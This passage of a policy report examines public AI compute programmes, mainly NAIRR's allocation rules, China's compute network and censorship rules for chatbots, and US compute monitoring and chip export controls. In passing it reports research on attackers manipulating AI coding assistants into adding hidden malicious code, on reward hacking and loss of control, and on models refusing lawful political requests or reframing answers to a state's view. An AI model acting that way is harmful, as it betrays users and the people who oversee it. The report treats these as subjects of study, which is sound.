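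So far the critics have been partly right. NAIRR relies on companies for access to the leading commercial models, and many of its federal machines run on Nvidia chips. But university centres have provided useful computing, including while three of the largest commercial clouds were on pause. Their machines can support hundreds of academic projects but are much too small to train a model that could rival the companies' best.

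### What was built

The NAIRR Pilot adopted the task force's basic structure of an agency steering committee and a federal programme office, but its published governance structure and the NSF's terms for the operations centre omit much of the outside oversight.

| | Task force plan, 2023 | Pilot, from 2024 | Operations centre terms, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | One independent organisation | Several NSF-funded teams under a federal office | One outside organisation under a federal office |
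| Ethics board | Yes | None listed | None listed |
| Outside evaluator | Yes | None listed | Optional |
| Voice for users | User committee | User group | User forum with an elected board |
| Public information on projects | Team, data, methods and expected results | Lead researcher, title, abstract and resources | Abstracts, fields, institutions and usage statistics |

The elected user forum is a gain for researchers because the operations centre must let it act independently. However, its job is to share good practice and report users' needs. It has no power over who gets computing time and is not meant to hear appeals.

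The centre is less independent than the task force's plan suggests. It must follow the vision and goals that the NSF and other agencies set. The NSF will review its performance after two years, and continued funding depends partly on "NAIRR priorities". If the centre objected to a politically motivated change in those priorities, it would risk its budget.

### How a proposal is judged

Researchers can apply at any time, using an e-mail address from their institution. The project must involve AI, and everyone on it must work through an eligible organisation physically in the United States. Foreign citizens can take part, but they can't use a few of the machines. The proposal can be at most three pages long and must include the scientific goal, a calculation of the computing time, the technical help the team needs, and a list of every member, including students.

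Reviewers assess proposals about once a month, with at least two people reading each one. They consider whether the project fits the official focus areas, is ready to start and is technically feasible. They also ask whether the team needs NAIRR's resources, has enough experience and has justified the amount of computing it wants.

A second committee then matches the successful proposals to machines, and can reduce a request or move it to a different machine. It includes a representative of every organisation that supplies resources, including companies. Dahan and colleagues explain that applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the other partners. This would help a researcher who plans to expose flaws in a partner company's model, but she could not use any company's resources.

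Applicants learn the result within three months. Successful teams have a year to use their computing time, and must submit progress reports and make their results public. A quicker route for tests lasting up to three months takes about two weeks and requires only an online form.

Faulty arithmetic is a common reason for rejection. Michael and Middelkoop give the example of a team that asked for 18,000 hours on machines with four GPUs each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The team cited earlier sets of experiments that had used 1,000 or 2,000 GPU-hours but never said how many it planned to run. In a request that the presenters call excellent, the team divided 200 planned training runs among four tasks and based its estimate on the measured compute use of one earlier run.

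Rejecting a badly calculated request is reasonable, since someone else could have used the wasted computing time. But the task force called AI workloads "extremely difficult to estimate in advance", so an official who wanted to refuse a project for political reasons could nearly always find fault with the estimate.

Projects without a merit-reviewed grant also face more scrutiny. NAIRR provides computing but no money for salaries, so the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* says applicants should already have funding. They must also show that their methods are scientifically sound. Researchers with a grant can point out that other experts have already approved the work, so the NAIRR reviewers can concentrate on the computing. Those without one have to use part of the same three pages to prove the work's scientific merit.

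This saves reviewers from judging the same science twice, but it also lets grant decisions affect who gets compute. A researcher who lost a grant in the NSF's 2025 terminations also lost evidence that would have supported a request for computing time.

### How the focus areas changed

The NAIRR Pilot's first call for projects, in early 2024, had the theme "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". The Pilot sought projects that tested AI systems, controlled bias, made models easier to interpret, protected them from attack, or helped ensure that they followed "societal values" and safety guarantees. Projects on health care, the environment or education could be considered only "secondarily".

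The next call opened that May with many more focus areas. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists eight that cut across subjects, such as combining AI with simulations, and five for particular subjects. One of the five covered AI safety, reliability, security and privacy. The others were health, manufacturing, climate and the environment, and infrastructure such as farms and power grids.

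By September 2025 officials had cut the list to six areas, and the list was unchanged in January 2026. None mentions safety, bias, health or climate. The area closest to the original theme is work on methods that "enable scientific discovery and improve AI interpretability, security and trust". The others cover automation, sensitive data, simulations, open-source tools and training.

Each call allowed projects outside its focus areas, but only as a second priority. Reviewers score proposals partly on how well they fit the call, and when computing time is scarce, a second-priority project may never get any. Cancer researchers were at this disadvantage in early 2024, and people studying racial bias in AI may be now, unless reviewers accept that their work is about "trust".

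So far this looks like ordinary priority-setting. Officials announced the focus areas in advance and applied them to everyone. The current list also doesn't favor particular findings, because a study could fit it equally well whether it found a model secure or insecure.

NAIRR's broader goals have sometimes been less neutral. The task force wanted to "advance trustworthy AI", but an undated NSF brochure gives the goal as "Advance public trust in AI". A study that found serious flaws in a popular model would serve the task force's goal, but could well reduce public trust. The current wording, "advance AI interpretability, security and trust", is better for such a study because the study would at least count as security research. The task force also wanted to increase the diversity of AI talent, but that goal is now to expand the AI workforce.

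Some critical research on AI has continued under the new list. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* includes a project at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, where researchers found that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into adding hidden malicious code to programs. Another project, at Northeastern University, will let researchers examine how large language models process information internally. The imagined researcher looking for hidden goals in AI models could describe her work as either security or interpretability.

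These examples cannot show whether fewer safety or bias projects now get computing time, because NAIRR's public list covers only the projects that succeeded.

### Usage data and who can see it

NAIRR holds information about researchers from the moment they apply. Proposals contain the names, affiliations and roles of the whole team, the lead researcher's CV and details of related grants. To use some federal machines, applicants must also give each team member's citizenship. Once a project starts, the organisations that run the computers report how much of its allocation it has used, and the team describes its progress.

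Several groups can see parts of the information about NAIRR projects. Staff from a number of computing sites may review proposals, so the NAIRR Pilot told applicants to leave out confidential business information. Federal officials supervise allocations through the programme office. Technical staff at companies help allocate their companies' resources and track their use. The operations centre will have to share information, "as appropriate", with any evaluator or advisory board that the NSF sets up.

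The NAIRR Pilot acknowledged in 2024 that privacy protections vary by provider. The rules for a project's records may therefore depend on whether the matching committee assigns the project to a university machine or a company's cloud. Stricter monitoring makes sense for projects that use medical records or other protected data, and the task force proposed a separate secure zone for them.

NAIRR publishes a list of approved projects, with each one's lead researcher, title, abstract and resources. Unlike the user lists that Erich Bloch proposed to share with intelligence agencies in 1985, this list lets outsiders check who receives public compute. The records that NAIRR doesn't publish are more sensitive, especially students' names, detailed logs and rejected proposals. In describing the operations centre's duties, the NSF asks for cybersecurity and access controls but does not forbid the centre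 from giving usage data to other agencies.

### The CREATE AI Act

Congress could settle some of these questions by law. The CREATE AI Act, a bill to make NAIRR permanent, first appeared in July 2023. That version closely followed the task force's plan, with an interagency steering group and advisory committees, but it lapsed when the Congress ended. Its sponsors introduced a new version in 2025. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), a draft dated 22 June, would replace the new bill's entire text with a shorter plan.

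Under the draft, the NSF's director would establish NAIRR if he or she judged the pilot successful. The director "may" then choose an organisation outside government to run it through a merit-reviewed competition. The word "may" leaves some doubt about whether an outside operator is compulsory, although the rest of the draft is written as if there will be one. The operator would write NAIRR's policies, but the director would coordinate with it on how resources are allocated and used. The draft does not set a budget.

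Eligibility would be broad. Researchers, teachers and students based in the United States could apply if they belonged to a university, non-profit institution, federal agency or federally funded research centre, or to a small business with federal funding. The NSF's director and the White House science adviser could together add other categories of organisation. That power is safer than one to approve or exclude individual applicants. But the draft also says that an eligible organisation "may not operate within a foreign country of concern", a legal category that includes China. Read literally, this could exclude everyone at an American university with a campus there.

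The draft would require the operator to hire staff with expertise in privacy, ethics, civil rights and civil liberties, and to train new users in these subjects. It omits the annual training and the ethics board with outside members that the task force had wanted. The NSF's director would also have to review NAIRR's resources for ethical and civil-liberties concerns "pursuant to section 5603". That section covers eligibility, open-source software, fees and research security, but contains no procedure for such a review.

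The operator would publish an annual report on NAIRR's performance, resources and governance, but would not have to disclose how many applications it rejected, in which subjects or for what reasons. A report could therefore meet every requirement without revealing any political interference.

The draft contains no rule against using political criteria to allocate computing time, and no right of appeal. It requires merit review when the NSF chooses the operator but not when the operator chooses projects. The operator could adopt such protections in its own policies but could later drop them. The NSF could charge only the fees in a set schedule, which may vary by type of user but not by individual researcher. This would prevent it from favouring particular researchers with lower fees.

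Officials would still have to respect the First Amendment, and a researcher refused because of her opinions might win in court, but she would first need to find out why she was refused. When the NSF rejects a grant proposal, it sends the applicant the reviewers' comments and an explanation. The draft would not guarantee the same to applicants for NAIRR computing time.

The June text was unfinished, with the sponsor's name left blank, and it is unclear whether the committee has since adopted it. NAIRR's priorities and its protections for users therefore still depend largely on NSF decisions that a future director could reverse.

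## State-coordinated compute and content rules in China, 2022 to 2026

The Chinese state plans where the country's largest computing centres go and decides what AI services may tell the public about politics. Both the regulator's own announcements and outside experiments document this political censorship. There is much less evidence that the state uses its influence over compute to censor research.

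### The national computing network

In 2022 the government launched "East Data, West Computing", a programme that steers new data centres toward eight national hubs. Several are in western regions, where land and electricity cost less than in the coastal cities that create most of the demand. By 2023 China had 14 national supercomputing centres, 633 large data centres and 60 centres for AI computing, according to Hanso (2025), writing for an Estonian security institute.

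Six state bodies jointly issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* that year, with targets for each year to 2025. A translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the industry and education ministries, the central bank and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) among the six. The CAC regulates the internet and also enforces the political rules for AI.

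Official figures put China's AI computing capacity at 780,000 petaflops in August 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025), and at 1.88 million by the end of March 2026, according to CGTN (2026). An H100 runs at roughly one petaflop, so the newer figure equals about 1.9 million H100s on paper, but it does not show how many chips are in use or how well they work together. More than 80% of the capacity was in the eight hubs.

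These national totals do not separate state-owned machines from private ones. The state's share is probably large, since the trade site Seetao describes three state-owned phone companies (China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom) as core builders of the network. But the three compete with specialist data-centre firms and cloud companies such as Alibaba.

The state can also influence machines it does not own. By spring 2026, a national platform that monitors computers and sends them work had connected 1.37 million petaflops of computing power, nearly three-quarters of the national total if both figures count the same kinds of machines. An expert quoted by China Daily (2026) said that scheduling requires real-time data on where computers are, how much work they have and how fully they are used. Officials could use these data for surveillance only if they combined them with records of users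 and projects.

Chinese local governments issue compute vouchers, which companies and laboratories can spend on rented machines. Officials decide who qualifies, so they can favour a field or a firm without owning the machines. To help Chinese chipmakers, central officials have also discouraged purchases of some foreign chips. Together with US export controls, this leaves researchers with fewer good chips and makes state-provided computing time more valuable.

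### What AI services must refuse and must answer

China's main rules for chatbots and similar services are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu, of Stanford and Princeton, summarise them in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). Services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European research institute that studies Asia.

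The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can fine companies or shut them down. After a campaign that began in April 2025, it reported that the AI company BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and that the security firm 360 had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. The CAC's report is stronger evidence of deliberate censorship than any experiment on the models, because in it the regulator describes what it made companies do.

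A national standard in force since November 2025 describes how companies should test their services. It lists 31 risks, according to CSET's full translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Eight of them, including subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography, come under "socialist core values," and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest include privacy violations, defamation, stolen trade secrets and unreliable medical information, which many other governments also regulate.

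| Test material | Minimum size | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords for filtering | 10,000, updated weekly | The "core values" risks and discrimination |
| Questions to check the model's answers | 2,000, updated monthly | All 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500, updated monthly | The "core values" risks and discrimination |
| Questions the model must answer | 500, updated monthly | China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among others, plus gender, age, occupation and health |

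At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The standard sets the number and subjects of the questions, but companies write them themselves.

The last row of the table matters most for understanding the experiments on Chinese models, because it means a company cannot pass by making its model refuse every question about Chinese politics. The model has to answer questions about the political system and the country's history without harming the "national image", so companies have an incentive to train it to give approved answers.

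Political filtering starts before training, when companies must reject any data source if more than 5% of a sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, which includes content that harms the national image. A model may therefore have little information about a banned subject, even if nobody trained it to refuse questions about it.

The standard also requires companies to scan what users type and suspend service to those who repeatedly enter prohibited content. Models that run on a phone or laptop must keep safety logs that can be uploaded or exported. These rules could affect researchers too, because testing a chatbot for censorship means asking it many forbidden questions.

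DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and an institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard. CSET doubts that the government can enforce the standard's stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### Asking Chinese and foreign models the same questions

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in Chinese and English. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that Chinese censors had removed from social media. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

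BaiChuan refused about 60% of questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Chinese models also gave shorter answers and were sometimes badly wrong. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

These differences could arise without deliberate censorship by AI companies. Chinese censors have been deleting material from the internet for decades, so a model trained on what remains will have gaps. Pan and Xu tested this explanation by comparing languages, expecting more refusals in Chinese if training data mattered. Every model did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

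Pan and Xu also looked at 30 less sensitive questions. The Chinese models came much closer to the American ones on these, which suggests that weaker technology or different customer tastes do not explain most of the gap. They also noted that ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model released before the 2023 measures took effect. This is weak evidence because ChatGLM is only one model and came from an academic group. They accept that their study cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals. Most of the models they tested date from 2023.

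Developers can pass on official views through training data without meaning to. In *State media control influences large language models*, a paper in Nature, Waight, Yang and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 2 model extra training on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, Fortune). Its answers were then friendlier to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. American commercial models also described Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English, in 69% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88% for Claude Opus.

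Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a more precise test using 216 political requests in which only the city names and the word for the government changed. For example, the same request for help with a petition might name Beijing, Washington or an invented town. All the activities were lawful and peaceful. The table gives the percentage of English requests that each group of four models refused.

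| Developers | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The same models helped much more readily with the same activity elsewhere, so general caution cannot explain the gap. The Chinese model Kimi, for instance, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but directed users in China to official channels.

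The Chinese models also refused requests to help organise people more often than requests to express an opinion (59.7% against 32.6%). Even when the requests supported the government, they refused 53.7% of those to mobilise people and 23.6% of those to express an opinion. The pattern fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors cared more about collective action than about criticism. It also fits the 2023 measures, which single out services with a capacity for "social mobilization".

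Chinese models refused 42% of requests to express criticism, and not simply because they mistook criticism for mobilisation. When Liu and colleagues asked four Chinese models to classify the requests instead of helping with them, one sometimes refused, but the other three recognised 95.2% of the purely critical requests as involving no mobilisation.

Neither study can separate the effects of law, training data and company caution. American models also refused more requests about China, although Chinese content rules do not govern most of them. Meta's Oversight Board found a similar pattern in ten commercial models from DeepSeek and five American companies. Osmonbekov reports that the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism in five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% in five freer ones. In some refusals, the models cited local laws even though the tests took place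 in Australia.

Comparing languages does not settle the question either. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found DeepSeek more biased about Taiwan in English than in Chinese, the opposite of what we would expect if Chinese training data were the only cause. The company may have tuned its English answers for foreign readers, but the paper calls this explanation speculative. Liu and colleagues found that the difference between requests about China and requests about other countries was 42 points smaller in Chinese than in English, partly because the models avoided the request without openly refusing in 23% of their Chinese answers, compared with 2% of their English ones.

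Counting refusals may increasingly understate censorship. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models that interpret images. Two older Chinese models refused 9% and 11% of prompts, while the newest refused 0.1%, less than any of the foreign models. Newer models more often answer from the state's point of view. The standard lists questions that models must answer, which gives companies a reason to make this change, but nobody has shown that the list caused it.

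*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested for political filtering by giving 19 models 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that the military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen protests. For ten of the models, willingness to help was less than ten percentage points lower with these claims than with harmless ones. The paper attributes part of the low scores of two Chinese developers to censorship.

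Small samples can mislead in research on model censorship. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that eight models seemed to censor questions about Western countries more than comparable questions about China when tested with eight prompts, but the effect disappeared with 32.

### Safety research that the state permits

Chinese scientists can study many of the dangers that worry safety researchers elsewhere. In the six months before May 2024, they published nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced models, according to *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Some tested whether models seek power or show signs of self-awareness.

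Companies also do such work. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covered DeepSeek's efforts in 2026 to prevent reward hacking, where an AI system scores well by exploiting flaws in how people measure success. Concordia also runs its own tests of advanced models. In May 2026 it reported that protection against misuse was improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. It was therefore able to publish an unwelcome finding on one of the most sensitive technical questions in AI.

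Officials have encouraged some of this research. In September 2026, Concordia reported that China's AI regulator had warned about loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, and that a standards body had published a third version of its AI safety framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes an earlier version as non-binding and says the CAC guided it. The standards body has since proposed limits on how independently AI agents may act and ways for people to intervene, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

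Loss of control over AI is still not a top priority in China. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank called the risk real but ranked it medium to low because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. As late as January 2026, Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI.

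The China Media Project (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that the Communist Party's goals place "serious constraints" on companies and scientists, and that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies. These criticisms are compatible with the research record, because a government can welcome work on keeping AI under human control and still punish work that embarrasses the Party.

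The Chinese word *anquan* adds to the confusion because it means both "safety" and "security". Official "AI safety" work can include both tests for hidden goals and tests of whether a chatbot follows the Party's account of history. Chinese companies have to study political refusals closely to pass their own assessments, but they have little reason to publish the results.

Export controls could soon affect publication as well. In October 2026 the government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for large models, agents and computing clusters. Technologies already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). Access to models through an online programming interface would also be exempt, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter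 grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

The exemption makes the proposal milder than Joseph Meyer's 1977 reading of US arms-export law, under which publishing a paper on codes could be an illegal export. But it covers only work that is "already public", so a scientist with an unpublished method on the restricted list might need permission before sharing it with a foreign colleague. It is unclear whether the same would apply to submitting it to a foreign journal.

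### What control of compute adds

The Chinese government has more direct ways to stop research than withholding computers. Its regulators can keep an AI service off the market or close the company behind it. Most universities and research institutes are public institutions that government departments create and lead, according to a note in a CSET translation. These departments can influence budgets, appointments and research plans, and a scientist who wants to keep her job may drop a subject before asking for computing time.

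Withholding compute would also be a poor way to stop the most politically sensitive research, which often needs little of it. Pan and Xu needed about 14,500 answers per model in each language, and Liu and colleagues needed only 228. Both teams mainly used models that others were already running. To prevent such studies, officials would have to block researchers' accounts or the publication of their papers.

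Control of compute could add more to the state's power over research when a project is large. The CAC's filing rules apply when a company offers a service to the public, so they do not cover a model that stays inside a laboratory. If a team wanted to retrain one of the largest Chinese models to remove its political filters and study the effects, officials could deny it chips and stop the work months before there was a service to register. This could also work against private researchers, whose careers the state does not directly control.

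None of these experiments tracked applications for computing time, so they cannot show whether a state computing centre has ever rejected a project because of its subject. The CAC was involved in both the 2023 computing plan and the content rules, which gives it an opportunity to connect the two but is not evidence that it has.

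## Rules for monitoring and licensing compute, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, US officials tried several ways to monitor and restrict AI compute that the government does not own. They aimed at the largest AI companies and at buyers in rival countries, and set most of the limits far above what academics use. But the records and chip features needed to enforce such rules would also let a government watch much smaller users.

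### The case for governing AI through compute

Sastry and colleagues made a detailed case for rules on monitoring and licensing compute in February 2024. The nineteen authors, who worked at OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, disagreed about which measures were desirable, so their paper surveys options more than it recommends a programme. It describes how governments could use compute to find out who is developing advanced AI, to favour some projects over others, and to stop people who break the rules.

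Large clusters are hard to hide and the biggest training runs take weeks or months, so a regulator could learn of a dangerous project before it ended. Developers would report their biggest training runs, and chipmakers might record each transfer of an advanced chip in an international registry. Rival countries might also race less if each could check what the other was building. Sastry and colleagues cite the Cold War "missile gap", when American overestimates of Soviet missiles created pressure to build more.

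Public compute programmes such as NAIRR already favour some projects over others. Sastry and colleagues suggest using this power to speed up defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, so that the defences exist before such attacks become easy to carry out. They also want oversight of subsidised academic projects, because poorly supervised funding in other fields has sometimes paid for unjustifiably risky research. This is a serious reason for a public programme to ask what its users are doing. But officials would have to predict which projects will do good, and they call allocation "a blunt tool" because such predictions are often unreliable.

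A cloud company could enforce the rules by suspending customers who ignore them. Engineers could also design chips that cannot be connected into very large clusters, or that stop working without a valid digital licence. Sastry and colleagues call these chip-based measures highly speculative and would consider the most drastic ones only against extreme dangers. They think prevention is justified for a catastrophe because no company could pay for the damage afterwards.

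### Warnings and guardrails

Sastry and colleagues warn that governments could use their powers over compute to violate civil liberties and entrench authoritarian rule. People do so much on computers that monitoring computation can expose almost any part of their lives. A regulator's files on the largest training runs would attract spies, and officials who left to work for a competitor could take a company's secrets with them. Hackers might seize control of a remote off switch. Large companies might also influence the regulator to serve their own interests.

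The paper proposes five guardrails:

- leave small-scale computing and ordinary chips alone;
- use methods that reveal as little private information as possible;
- restrict compute in advance only where the harm would be too great to put right later;
- review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year;
- limit by law what regulators may do, what they may ask and whom they may ask, with court review, internal inspectors, protection for whistleblowers and public reports.

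Exempting small-scale computing would help academics most, because the regulator would not deal with them. The legal limits would matter more to a researcher whom officials had already singled out. None of the five measures specifically forbids officials from treating projects differently because of what the research might find. Such unequal treatment is the main danger when a government allocates computing time itself.

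### The 10²⁶ threshold

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the reporting threshold was only 10²³ FLOP, because even a small model of that kind might help someone design a biological weapon. Owners also had to report clusters with fast internal connections and a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100 chips.

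Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, which is what an H100 delivers at 40% of its peak speed. A company with 10,000 chips would then reach the general threshold in

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 289 days.

An academic project that takes 10,000 chip-hours performs

10,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10²² FLOP,

or about one seven-thousandth of the threshold. Even the imagined researcher who wants 256 GPUs for six weeks would use less than half a percent of it. Sastry and colleagues wrote that only large companies would operate at this level, since renting that much compute would cost at least $100 million. The prices and speeds they assume actually give a bill of around $500 million.

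The biological threshold is much lower, and a university laboratory with 256 of the same chips could pass it in 11 days. Whether a threshold covers academic projects therefore depends on the number officials choose, and they may come under pressure to lower it as algorithms improve. Developers can also stay below a threshold by giving an existing model a little more training, copying a large model's abilities into a smaller one, or using more computing power when the model answers questions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, cites research on these loopholes. A regulator who lowered the threshold to close them could bring academic projects under the rule.

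Keeping the threshold fixed causes a different problem, because the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months and the threshold therefore covers more companies each year. Academic projects would take longer to reach it. Even if the compute used by the 10,000-hour project grew equally fast, it would take more than six years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that such reporting was administratively workable, though nobody had tested whether the reports would be accurate when companies had reason to cheat. California adopted the same 10²⁶ figure in its 2025 law on frontier AI. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP, which 10,000 chips would reach in about a month. Developers of models above that level must assess and reduce the models' risks and report serious incidents. The Act exempts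 models built solely for scientific research.

The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers to report their own compute, according to Ansari. None has set up an independent technical check. This avoids intrusive monitoring, but a dishonest company could under-report a training run with little risk of discovery. The US repeal also showed that an executive order gives little security to anyone. A president can drop the whole reporting duty, as Trump did, but could just as easily keep it and remove the threshold that protects small users.

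### Know-your-customer rules

Biden's order also required the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but does not appear to have finalized it.

Know-your-customer rules resemble the checks that banks make. In the fuller versions that Ansari describes, a cloud company would ask who owns the customer, who its key staff are and why it wants the compute. The last question could matter most to researchers, who would have to state their topics. Developers could avoid the rules by dividing their work among several cloud companies or renting machines in a country without such rules. The rules would also not cover computers that a university owns.

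Under one proposal, cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reached a set fraction of the legal limit, without looking at the customer's code or data. Sastry and colleagues think that checks limited to direct buyers of very large amounts of compute would barely affect consumers' privacy. Sceptics answer that as AI companies use more compute, even a high limit will eventually cover much of the industry.

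The idea came back in a weaker form in June 2026, when Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act. Existing export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the best chips but do much less to stop them from renting the same chips remotely. According to IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), the bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. If the law defined misuse vaguely, a cautious company might report ordinary research because of the researchers' nationality.

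### Export controls and the diffusion rule

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The controls also cover the machines that make such chips. Ansari notes that the controls themselves give officials no way to see where a chip goes after its sale or what its owner does with it.

Officials decide by country and buyer, which blocks much harmless work along with dangerous work. Sastry and colleagues add that export controls can leave researchers from some backgrounds feeling that the government is targeting them personally. NSF officials faced a similar problem in 1985, when they could easily check a visiting scientist's nationality but not whether he would misuse a supercomputer.

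In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended chip controls to most of the world. Under its AI diffusion rule, eighteen close allies could buy chips fairly freely, countries under a US arms embargo were largely barred from buying them, and most other countries had a national limit on how many they could buy. Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips did not count toward that limit. The White House said this would cover most purchases by universities and research organisations. A foreign university could therefore have bought, without a licence, several times the 256 GPUs that the imagined researcher needs.

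The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. Since then it has allowed some sales to China that earlier rules would have blocked. In December 2026 it was still approving exports of Nvidia's H200 case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). At the time, Congress was preparing to block sales of the more powerful Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.

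### Checking where chips are

Smuggling has led Congress to consider location checks on chips. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, which was not yet law. The text takes language from three export-control bills, including the Chip Security Act, according to *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The Chinese government had denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

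*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips abroad. The mechanism could be software, hardware or regular visits by auditors, as long as it helped show whether someone had diverted the chip. Rehman has no legal training but makes a good practical objection to the visits. If owners know when inspectors are coming, they can move illegal chips beforehand.

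The most demanding option is a "ping", in which a server sends the chip a coded challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer unless someone has copied the chip's secret key.

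The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could meet the requirements. The staff put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia already sells a tool for monitoring chips across data centres, and the tool could show which country the chips are in.

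Independent assessments support Foster on feasibility. Ansari rates software pings as near-term, meaning they need engineering work but no new science, and cites an estimate that setting up and running the servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". CSET expects pings to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. But it finds significant shortcomings that it thinks policymakers have neglected, and recommends physical inspections to follow up suspicious results.

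A ping shows roughly where a chip is and perhaps whether it is switched on, but not what job it is running, so it reveals very little about research. The March version also covered only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it would not have applied to a machine that stayed at an American university. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. This could also keep the raw location records from the government.

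The bigger concern is what a government might add later, such as "region locking", a proposal Ansari describes in which a chip stops working if it cannot prove its location. A failed check or a diplomatic dispute could then leave a foreign laboratory unable to use hardware it had paid for.

### What computing records reveal about research

Chips and their operators can report more than a chip's location. The table lists what they can report, from information that a cloud company collects before a job starts to the contents of the job itself.

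| Information | What it shows | What someone could infer about the topic | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Customer, owners, key staff, stated purpose | Often the topic itself | Near-term as a general rule |
| Billing records | Type of chip, number of hours, how the chips connect | Size and timing of the project | Usable now |
| Power use | Long periods of heavy computing | Almost nothing | Usable now for rough detection |
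| Traffic and chip activity | Whether the job trains an AI model | Whether the project builds a model or tests one | Usable now if customers cooperate |
| Code and data | Methods, models and material | Nearly everything | Not rated |

Network traffic helps distinguish kinds of AI work because a model that serves the public constantly exchanges data with the internet, while a training run mostly reads data stored nearby. According to research that Ansari cites, software trained to recognise these patterns, together with power use and chip activity, has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested this software on customers who disguise their work.

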